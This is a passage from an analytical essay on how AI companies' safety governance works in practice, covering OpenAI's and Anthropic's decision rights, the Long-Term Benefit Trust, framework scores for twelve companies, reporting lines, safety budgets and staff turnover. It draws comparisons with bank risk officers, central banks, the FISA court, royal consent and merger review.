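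Anthropic still has some written duties to hold back. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. A company in a tight race with careless rivals would meet neither condition, so it could pause, as Anthropic stresses, but would not have to.

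Anthropic's policy covers records more fully than OpenAI's. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. In 2024 the company published a list of its lapses, including a round of tests it finished three days late. A lab that reports small breaches is somewhat more likely to report large ones, but Anthropic has no explicit duty to tell the public if the chief executive overrides the officer.

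### Whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust has power

The trust's most important power lies outside the safety policy. It elects a majority of Anthropic's seven directors through a special class of shares with no economic value. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, trustees may not directly hold company stock, and the trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended. A single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

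Critics argued well before the filing that the trust might be powerless, because stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. If so, the trust could lose its powers by using them against the company's owners, and trustees who knew this might never try. The filing shows that the co-founders are the stockholders most relevant to this concern. An assessor would need the exact terms on who can amend the trust's powers, what majority they need, and whether the trustees must agree.

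The trust is also badly placed to stop a particular launch. Launches do not need its approval outside the marginal-risk clause, so it would have to elect new directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. That could take longer than the launch itself.

There are good reasons to doubt that the trust is powerless. Directors choose the chief executive and approve changes to the safety policy, so whoever elects most of the directors has a say in both. The trust also appears to control its own membership, because Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as its newest member. If trustees pick their own successors freely, executives can't pack the trust with allies. The April 2026 revision also added to the trust's powers, which the company could have left unchanged if it wanted the trust to be merely symbolic.

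The reply is convincing about the long run, when the trust can shape who leads Anthropic and which rules they work under, but much less so about a dispute that leadership wants to settle within a month. In such a dispute, the trust's best written tool is the marginal-risk clause, which depends on someone else's reading of "major role".

### How twelve companies' frameworks compare

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about decision rights than most of their competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher drafted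 the governance scores, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first on governance with 49%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. The median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing clause for each criterion would have scored 75%, so the low marks don't simply reflect impossible standards. The weakest area was independent challenge to management. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

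Google DeepMind scored 12%. Version 2.0 of its framework named three internal councils that dealt with safety decisions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". An assessor can't examine the membership, independence or record of an unnamed body. Stelling and colleagues point out that the same revision allowed Google DeepMind to justify a deployment by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve that argument when it plays a major role.

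xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 16% on governance overall, but only 10% for its account of how it decides whether to launch and 0% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Its draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In August 2025 the company published a final version without them, a month after it had released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's limits. xAI did better on protection for whistleblowers, with 75%. Both companies may have revised their frameworks since.

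The table lists the powers the documents give each body. For Google DeepMind and xAI, it relies on the study's account of their 2025 texts.

| Body | Written power | Must a launch wait for its yes? | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | No | The chief executive, whose office also appoints the group |
| OpenAI's board, through its safety committee | Reviews and may reverse | No | Leadership, by launching before the board acts |
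| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves | Yes, for "relevant" decisions | Unclear: no rule for a deadlock with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors; approves some Risk Reports | Only if marginal risk plays a "major role" | Whoever decides that it doesn't, or can amend the trust |
| Google DeepMind's "governance function" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
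| xAI: no clear decision-maker | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The study's scores can't replace reading the clauses. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver both scored 90% on board-level oversight. But Naver's board or risk committee makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI's board may reverse a decision the chief executive has already made, and that difference matters in a conflict. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead, yet Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

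The researchers acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, and that they could not see what companies do in practice. A careful lab with a short document would therefore score badly, while a lab that ignored a long one would score well. xAI had released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework led people to expect. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

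### What the law adds to the text

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code asks them to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at each level of the organisation, and to give those people adequate resources. It separates the people who own a risk, and so make decisions about it, from those who oversee, monitor or check them. A company can do all of this without giving anyone a veto. In its published answer, OpenAI assigns oversight to the Irish directors and leaves the final decision with the chief executive.

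The Code may still help an assessor who works for a regulator. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office their full framework, and OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a longer document. The longer document may contain decision rights that the summary leaves out, so a regulator who has it should check it for a deadlock rule or a deadline for briefing the board before drawing conclusions from their absence in the summary.

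California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A clear rule puts a company at more risk of a fine than a vague one, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "as appropriate" to "must".

It also matters which document the law covers. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law, but keeps its decision rights in the older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses the Californian requirements in separate documents. An assessor who finds a strong clause should check whether an outsider can enforce the document containing it, or whether the company can change or break that document and face only some bad publicity.

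### How much a written power should count

A document can show that a veto carries no formal authority. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the clearest example, since the chief executive may reject its advice, decide without it and replace its members. The group might still get its way in practice, as subordinates often do in Aghion and Tirole's model, for instance because the chief executive fears that researchers would resign if he overruled it. But the evidence for that would have to come from how people at OpenAI behave.

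A written veto proves much less, because it is easy to write and leadership may never expect to face it. Anthropic's officer may have an undisputed right to refuse and still give way to a chief executive who controls her career. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that 90% of labs with a real veto have a written power to block, and that 60% of labs with an empty veto have one too. Finding the clause has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, which raises the probability that the veto is real from 50% to 60%. Finding no such clause has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

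Both ratios would move towards 1 if regulators required every lab to have a written veto. If 98% of labs with real vetoes and 95% of labs with empty ones had the clause, the ratio would be only 1.03 for finding it and 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, for not finding it. Few labs would lack the clause, so an assessor would usually learn more from the details a company can still choose, such as who breaks a deadlock, how early the board hears of a launch, and whether the company must publish an override.

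## Reporting lines, dismissal and budgets

A head of safety with a written right to refuse a launch still has to find the problem, be willing to object, and get the objection to someone who can enforce it. Her reporting line, employment terms and budget affect all three. Almost nobody outside the company hears what people say in a launch meeting, but outsiders can often learn something about these arrangements from company announcements of appointments and news reports of reorganisations.

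### How structure could decide a conflict

Suppose a model is dangerous and leadership wants to launch it anyway. The safety function has to notice the danger, object, and prevail, so the probability that it stops the launch is

$$P(\text{stop}) = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{object} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{prevail} \mid \text{object}).$$

If each of these three probabilities is 80%, the safety function stops about half of such launches. If one is only 10%, it stops at most one in ten, even if the other two are certain.

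Staff and computing power mainly affect whether anyone notices a problem. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes skilled researchers and many hours on the same chips that the research and product teams want. If the head of research or product allocates the chips, safety testers may get only what is left in the weeks before a launch, when they need chips most. An allotment that the product chain of command can't take back would prevent this.

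Pay and the threat of dismissal mainly affect whether anyone objects. If the chief executive can dismiss the safety head, she risks her job by objecting to a launch, and she may fail to stop it anyway. The form of her pay matters as well as the amount, because if most of it is company stock, a delay may cost her money, especially shortly before the company goes public. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put the possible size of OpenAI's planned public offering at $1 trillion. People whose formal job is to check safety can also come under pressure, as Boeing's safety delegates did.

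Under Swiss banking rules, which KPMG reproduces, a bank's governing body appoints and removes both the chief executive and the chief risk officer. A chief executive who wants to dismiss an awkward risk officer must persuade the directors first.

The reporting line mainly affects whether an objection prevails. If the safety head reports to the executive who is building the model, that executive can settle the dispute before the chief executive or the board hears of it. A direct line to the board lets the objection reach the only people inside the company who can overrule the chief executive, though they may still side with him.

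### What the standing of bank risk officers predicted

Banks offer a way to test some of this. For decades they have employed chief risk officers to restrain traders and executives who earn more by taking risks. Listed banks also have to describe their management in public filings, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which of them had taken too much risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From filings for 1994 to 2009 they built an index of six items:

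- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive officer of the company
- whether the officer was among its five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, without stock and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

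They weighted the items with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of items that accounts for the most variation in the data, so they didn't have to decide which items mattered most.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's stock over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. When the index was one standard deviation higher, tail risk the following year was 5.4% lower in comparisons across banks and 13.2% lower in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. These reductions are relative to the 4.7% average, so they are modest, lowering the loss to about 4.4% or 4.1%. In the crisis years, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand had 10.6% lower tail risk and fewer bad loans.

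By 2008 all of the banks had a risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so having one no longer distinguished them. The officers' standing varied much more, and they were among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations.

Looking for just one item from the index at an AI lab would be a mistake. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced the index with two separate measures, the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight, neither significantly predicted tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. In the crisis years, the lower tail risk seemed to come mainly from board oversight. The pay measure is also rough, because banks disclose pay only for their top five earners and the researchers usually had to assume that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth. A lab should get little credit for giving its safety head a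 large salary if it changes nothing else.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found enough detail on reporting lines at 85 US banks. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

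The average bank in this group lost 26% of its stock market value between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other differences, the researchers found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks with neither this arrangement nor one where the officer reported to the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Return on equity, a measure of profit, was roughly 10 points higher with a risk officer reporting to the board and 17 points lower with one reporting to the chief executive.

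The gap of about 50 points in stock returns is very large, and it depends on 13 banks. The researchers estimated 16 effects at once from 85 observations. One or two unusual banks in a group of six or seven could produce much of the difference, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

In the same analysis, having a dedicated risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, this means a bank with a committee did better than a bank without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year. The average committee met about four times. An assessor should therefore ask how often a lab's safety committee meets, not just whether it exists.

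Banks with a higher share of independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some versions of the analysis they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which meant taking risks that later went badly. A direct line to the board may help little at an AI lab if the directors want growth as much as the chief executive does.

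### Did the structure cause the caution?

A cautious bank may avoid dangerous investments and also appoint a powerful risk officer. The officer's power would then correlate with low losses without having prevented any. The correlation can also understate the officer's effect, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to manage them.

Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to test whether banks chose their controls to fit their risks. If so, the banks with the worst losses should have strengthened their controls most afterwards. They didn't, and from 1999 to 2009 their controls scored lower than other banks'. This suggests that some banks had a lasting culture of weak controls and high risk.

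The researchers tried in several ways to tell whether stronger controls reduced risk or whether a bank's culture explained both. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that stays the same. They also predicted a bank's later score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000, reasoning that a bank's own appetite for risk couldn't have caused its rivals' changes. In another test, they accounted for each bank's past tail risk. Stronger controls went with lower tail risk in every test. The researchers concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole relationship, though they thought both explanations were important and hard to tell apart. One weakness of the comparison with similar banks is that banks of the same size may share lines of business as well as ideas about risk officers.

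Aebi and colleagues had less protection against the problem. They measured governance in 2006, so the crisis losses can't have caused the reporting lines. But they couldn't rule out that some other difference between the banks explained both.

Reverse causation is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to know whether forcing a lab to change its reporting lines would make it safer. It is less serious for an assessor who only wants to predict what a lab will do, because if cautious leaders tend to create strong safety posts, a strong post is still evidence of cautious leaders. But it may then be evidence only that leaders agree with the safety function, not that the safety function would win if they changed their minds.

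Neither study observed a conflict case. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that, to satisfy supervisors, banks appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers". Their results are evidence against this for the average bank, but a few banks in the sample could still have had powerless risk officers with impressive titles.

### When the law says one thing and turnover another

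Central banks have a similar problem, because a government that wants low interest rates before an election may pressure a governor whose independence the law protects. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared law with practice in 72 countries by scoring each central bank's legal independence and counting how often its governor changed.

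The two measures often gave different results. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing countries, where the turnover of central bank governors was the better predictor. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors resigned when the government or the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

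Fast turnover is better evidence of weak authority than slow turnover is of strong authority. A central bank governor who leaves with every new finance minister can't resist any of them for long, but one who stays for twenty years may be independent or obedient. Similarly, if heads of safety each leave within a year or so, none has time to build the knowledge and allies needed to win a dispute with the chief executive. Long service is good evidence of authority only if the head of safety disagreed with leadership in that time.

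### OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026

In July 2026, WIRED reported, based on a memo by chief research officer Mark Chen, that OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been a vice president of research and the head of alignment (the work of making models behave as their developers intend), and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, replaced him on an interim basis, under Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

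An objection from Jain therefore normally has to go through two research executives before it reaches the chief executive. Both have responsibilities for the models she might want to stop. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints, may offer a shorter route.

It isn't clear how much independence OpenAI's safety organisation lost in July. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put the organisation under a research lead. An assessor would need to know whom Heidecke reported to in June, and whether he could go to the directors without that person's consent.

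Chen argued that the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He also told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. If a safety team first sees a model two weeks before launch, it can do little except approve it or start a dispute. A team that works with the researchers from the start can change the training data, or ask for better monitoring while that is still easy to add. According to TNW, critics argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

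Both sides may be right, because they are talking about different parts of the process. Suppose that under the old arrangement the safety function noticed 60% of serious dangers, objected to 80% of those it noticed, and prevailed in half of the resulting disputes. It would have stopped 24% of the dangerous launches that leadership wanted. If integration raises noticing to 90% but lowers the chance of prevailing to 30%, with the objection rate unchanged, the safety function would stop about 22%, almost the same share. The company would probably be safer on ordinary launches, where early advice often prevents a dispute. But the safety function would have less real authority, since it would lose 70% of its disputes instead of 50%. Chen makes a good case for integration, but it doesn't address the critics' point about what happens when research and safety disagree.

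Jain's position also depended on whether the job was permanent. An interim head who wants to keep the post has an extra reason not to annoy the people who will choose the permanent head. By 18 August a company spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety", without "interim".

### What happened to the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, telling TNW "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". Engadget corrected its earlier story and apologised for it in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW updated its article.

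The two accounts agree that separate research leaders handle the different kinds of risk, and that Scandinaro has moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. They differ mainly on whether these people still form a team. For an assessor, it matters more whether anyone below Jain still looks at all the risks together and can say that a model as a whole is too dangerous.

TNW also gave the argument for spreading the work across product teams. A central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and its members may be far from the engineers who understand the model. But a specialist inside a product team may depend on that team's manager for promotion. OpenAI says the specialists all report to Jain, which reduces this worry if she, rather than the product managers, sets their pay and priorities.

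Turnover in these posts has been high. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness in July 2024 and, Obsolete reported, had quietly stepped down before he announced a new role at the company the following spring. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months. Heidecke lasted two years as head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. OpenAI also closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

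This would be a poor record by the standard that Cukierman and his colleagues applied to central bank governors, but OpenAI loses other executives quickly too. TNW cites a count of twelve executive departures in 2026 by August, and the chief revenue officer announced hers after eight months, which doesn't suggest that OpenAI is indifferent to revenue. High turnover among safety leaders is therefore weaker evidence than it would be at a central bank, and an assessor should compare their time in post with that of other executives at the same company. It also matters whether they chose to leave. WIRED reported that Heidecke was leaving but did not say that he had been dismissed.

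Even so, when a safety post changes hands every few months, each successor has to learn the job while new models come out faster. This turnover weakens the safety function whatever the reason for the departures.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a stronger position on paper, because some decisions need the officer's approval. In October 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief executive would find it much harder to dismiss a co-founder than an interim head of department, especially now that the seven co-founders together control a majority in most shareholder votes. If Kaplan still holds the post, he can probably object without much risk of dismissal.

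Kaplan may have less reason to want to stop a launch, because as chief science officer he is responsible for the research that produces the models, and as a co-founder he has a large personal interest in the company's success. His position protects him from the chief executive, but he is still part of the product chain. Jain's main job is safety, but she has much less protection. It is hard to say which of them would be more likely to stop a launch that their chief executive wanted. At Anthropic, staff can also raise objections with the directors without the officer's support, through the feedback on Risk Reports.

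Google DeepMind has published less. In April 2025 it described a safety council led by co-founder Shane Legg and a second council co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim. These leaders were senior but part of management. The September 2025 framework no longer includes those names, so an outsider can't tell from it whether such a body could take a dispute to the board of Alphabet, the parent company.

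### Checking a budget: the 20% pledge

The value of a budget promise depends on its wording, even though having a number makes it look easier to verify than a promise of independence. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Lawfare describes the accompanying pledge, OpenAI's best-known budget promise, as 20% of the company's computing resources. In its announcement, OpenAI made a narrower promise of 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the next four years.

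The difference is large for a company that keeps buying chips. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing in the first year and triples that amount each year, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. A fifth of the total would be 800 units, while a fifth of the first year's capacity, supplied every year, would be 80 units, or 2% of the total. In the fourth year, the lab could keep the narrower promise in full while giving safety less than 1% of its computing.

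An assessor checking a company's pledge to spend a certain percentage on safety must first establish what total the percentage applies to and what counts as safety. Research on making models follow instructions can make them both safer and easier to sell, so a company can raise its safety budget by relabelling work it would have done anyway. The assessor should ask for a list of projects and exclude those that a product team would have funded.

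Even when a lab allots compute to its safety team in good faith, the researchers may not get it. The useful records are logs of what the team asked for, what it got, and how long it waited, particularly in the weeks before a launch. A team with a nominal 20% share might use only 6% if its jobs wait behind every large training run. The logs would also show who decided, which matters because a safety team has more independence with a small allotment that the research chief can't withdraw than with a large one that he can.

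No such logs are public for Superalignment, but Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute". He was in a good position to know, though he was leaving in protest. His complaint makes it unlikely that the team was getting the computing it needed, but because he gave no percentage, it doesn't show how far short of its pledge OpenAI fell. The company dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the four-year pledge, and a pledge to a named team is much harder to check once the team no longer exists.

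Headcount is a rougher measure that outsiders can follow through job profiles and the author lists of research papers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He also said that people doing this work were being "increasingly marginalized". A fall of nearly half while the company was growing is evidence that its priorities changed, though not that the change was a mistake. Fortune notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the threat overhyped. The merger of research and safety in 2026 makes safety staff harder to count, because one person may now reasonably belong to both.

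Budget independence matters most when a company is cutting back. In 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to reduce "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business, and the company closed its video app, Sora. If safety researchers depend on the managers making these cuts for chips and staff, they have to compete with the core business in every round of cuts.

### Which signs are cheap to stage

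Leadership can create many of these signs without giving up any control. For example, it can change the organisation chart with one memo and change it back with another. A sign is more convincing if it would deprive leadership of something in a real conflict, such as the ability to dismiss the person who objects.

| Sign | Cost of staging it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A safety title or committee | Very low | Number of meetings, and how long before launches they took place |
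| A reporting line to the board | Low | Records of meetings with directors without the chief executive |
| High pay for the safety head | Low for a rich company | How much is stock, and who sets the bonus |
| A percentage of computing | Low to announce, high to deliver | Logs of requests, waiting times and use |
| Dismissal only by independent directors | High | The contract, and how earlier heads left |
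| Long service after open disagreements | Very high | Whether the safety head kept her staff and budget too |

Some invented figures show how much it matters whether an arrangement is hard for a lab to accept. If 80% of labs with a real veto and 65% of labs with an empty one have a reporting line to the board, finding that line has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If 30% of labs with a real veto and 5% of labs with an empty one let only independent directors dismiss the safety head, finding that rule has a likelihood ratio of 6. Not finding it has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, so its absence is only weak evidence that the veto is empty. Most labs with real vetoes would lack the rule too, perhaps because their founders never expected to need it.

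## Escalations, conditions and changed proposals

A safety head who is hard to dismiss and can reach the board is well placed to object to a launch, but her objections may not change anything. Refusals are too rare to show whether they do. Most disagreements end before a refusal, when the committee asks for another test, the product team drops a feature, or the launch moves by two weeks. These events give an assessor more evidence, provided somebody kept the first version of the plan.

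Six kinds of event are worth counting:

- referrals, where someone formally sends a case to the safety function, or the safety function escalates it to a higher level
- conditions, where an approval takes effect only if the proposer does something first, such as adding monitoring
- delays, where a safety objection moves a training run or launch to a later date
- withdrawals, where the proposer drops a plan after learning that approval is unlikely
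- substantive changes, where the final plan differs from the first one in what the model can do, who can use it or how closely the lab watches it
- overruled objections, where a plan goes ahead against the safety function's stated view

Referrals show only how busy the safety function is. Conditions, delays, withdrawals and substantive changes to proposals show that it has influence, though sometimes over people who had little desire to resist. Overruled objections are the most direct evidence about real authority, but labs have the least reason to publish them.

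### A surveillance court that almost never refused

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may secretly watch or search people they suspect of working for a foreign power, and it normally hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, agencies made 33,900 requests and the court denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Many critics concluded that the court was a rubber stamp. Clarke argued in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the rate alone is almost no evidence of this. The government's lawyers tend to file requests they expect to win, because applications take time, losing is embarrassing, and thousands of past requests have taught them what the judges will accept. Requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps, which go to many different judges, had an approval rate of 99.93%.

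The judges also share their views before the government files a final application. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the process in letters to senators. The government first sends a proposed application, usually at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A court staff lawyer examines it, often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff then tell the government the judge's provisional view. The government can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The 99.97% figure covers only the final versions.

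From July to September 2013 the court counted the changes made before that point and found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, either to the information the government supplied or to the powers it received. The count excluded typing corrections. Walton had every reason to think the three months were typical, but he warned that much of the exchange was informal, so deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it could be "a judgment call".

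A 2015 law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish how many applications the court receives, grants, modifies and denies each year, which it does in the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The results depend heavily on whether the count starts from proposed or final applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave both sets of figures for surveillance and search requests in 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications that asked for electronic surveillance and modified eight of them, or 3%. The Administrative Office started from 257 proposed applications, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. By that count, the government failed to get exactly what it first asked for in 100 of 257 cases, or 39%.

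The counting rules used by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts would suit an AI lab well. Under the rules in its 2024 report, an application counts as denied if the government drops it after hearing that the court won't grant it. It counts as modified if the court shortens the authorisation or adds a new duty to report back. If the government only adds facts to satisfy the judge, the change isn't counted. In 2024 the court modified or partly denied 84 of the 351 applications it decided, or 24%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Walton's 24.4%, which included cases where the government only added facts.

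A change in counting rules can also look like a change in behaviour. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court denied 26 applications in full and 50 in part during 2017, compared with 21 rejections in the roughly 40 years before. The older statistics left out applications that the government had dropped after a warning. If the administrators already followed their present counting rules in 2017, part of the increase comes from including those cases for the first time.

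The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the 24.4% figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of pushback the court was giving. The figure gives equal weight to a demand for one more paragraph and a demand to drop a person as a target. The 15 partial denials in 2025 are better evidence of the court's authority, because in those cases it refused a target or a method that the government had asked for.

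The court also missed errors in applications it approved. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) examined 29 applications approved between 2015 and 2019, and the department then told the court of 209 errors in them, four of which it considered material. The judges had relied on facts that the FBI had supplied without properly checking them. A safety committee that reads only the product team's own test results has the same weakness, and it could demand changes to every launch and still miss the most dangerous problem.

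### A royal power that looked ceremonial

Some British bills need the monarch's consent before Parliament can finish debating them, because they affect royal powers, property or private interests. This consent is separate from royal assent, the formality that turns a finished bill into law. By convention, the monarch must accept ministers' advice, and a minister who asks for consent is implicitly advising the monarch to give it, so consent is very rarely withheld. According to UK Parliament, ministers who don't want consent granted never ask for it, which has the same practical effect as a refusal.

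A parliamentary committee concluded in UK Parliament's *Impact of Queen's consent on legislative process* (2014) that it had no evidence the process had ever changed legislation. Seven years later, two Guardian reporters found some in the National Archives. In 1973 the government was preparing a bill to reveal who owned shares in listed companies. The Queen's lawyers lobbied against it because disclosure of her holdings would be embarrassing, and ministers added an exception for shares owned by heads of state, governments and similar bodies. Verfassungsblog's *Consent to Govern* (2021) lists other bills that the palace lobbied to change, including ones on land leases, road safety and historic monuments. It calls the palace's statement that the monarch had never chosen to refuse consent "literally true" but misleading.

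The committee could hardly have found this evidence. The Conversation's *The Queen's gambit* reports that British law keeps communications with the monarch secret until at least five years after her death, and suggests that the 1973 papers may have escaped this rule because they came from a private solicitor. The changes also happened before ministers introduced the bills. Scottish Legal News' *Scottish government memo details secret changes sought by the Queen* quotes an official memo on the equivalent process in Scotland. Its author thought it "almost certain" that the government had changed some bills before introduction to address concerns about consent, and noted that a list of amendments would not include these changes. When an AI lab reports that its committee has never amended a launch plan, an assessor should ask when the plan became official, because the report may leave out changes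 made before then.

One Scottish case is much better documented. A 2020 bill to encourage shared heating networks allowed the compulsory purchase of land. The government asked for consent in January 2021, and in February officials wrote that the minister had agreed to an amendment that would address "concerns from Queen's solicitors". STV News' *Legislation amended after Queen’s lawyers raised ‘concerns’* reports that the emails were released under a freedom of information request. The emails link a dated text, an objection, a change and the person who agreed to it, which is evidence the 2014 committee never had.

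Buckingham Palace replied that it checks bills for technical accuracy and that this doesn't change their nature. The Scottish government said it had considered the exemption appropriate and that the minister had explained it to the Scottish Parliament, which agreed. Legal Cheek's *Legal experts highlight need for reform* (2021) quotes an expert who accepted that the Queen may have had some influence but said she could not actually have stopped a law. The expert also wondered whether she had more influence than a large party donor.

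The expert's objection is strong, and it matters for AI labs. A monarch who must follow ministers' advice has an empty veto by the definition used here, yet ministers changed bills to suit her. They gave up little by doing so, and in 1973 civil servants were looking for ways to satisfy her lawyers before they had asked a minister. Nobody knows what would have happened if the government had badly wanted her shareholdings published. Similarly, a long list of altered launches shows that a safety committee has influence, but not that it would win a conflict case.

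### Mergers that companies abandon

Competition authorities can block a merger, or allow it only if the companies change it, for instance by selling some of their shops. Lawyers see many deals before the authorities do, so they can say which ones their clients gave up. In 2007 the accounting firm Deloitte surveyed legal professionals for the UK's Office of Fair Trading. According to VoxEU's account of the survey, companies abandoned or altered about five mergers for every one that the authorities blocked or modified. VoxEU treats this as a lower bound because the survey missed some plans that companies dropped early.

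The ratio is five deals that companies dropped or changed by themselves for each intervention, whether the authority blocked the merger or modified it. If an authority blocked two mergers and modified eight, the ratio would imply 50 such deals, which is 25, not five, for each merger blocked.

The ratio also doesn't work for a veto that has never been used, because multiplying zero refusals by five gives an estimate of zero abandoned plans. An assessor has to look for abandoned plans directly.

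The surveys could overstate deterrence, since lawyers may overestimate the effect of their own advice and a company that was already losing interest in a deal may blame the regulator. The estimates also vary widely. The Centre for Competition Policy (2017) cites survey estimates that companies abandon between 4% and 18% of mergers because they expect the authority to object. In *Wider benefits of competition policy and enforcement*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority accepts that precise estimates are difficult but concludes that the deterrent effect is a multiple of the direct one. That seems fair for a regulator with a public history of blocking deals, but a safety committee that has never refused anything has given proposers much less reason to fear it.

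### What AI companies publish

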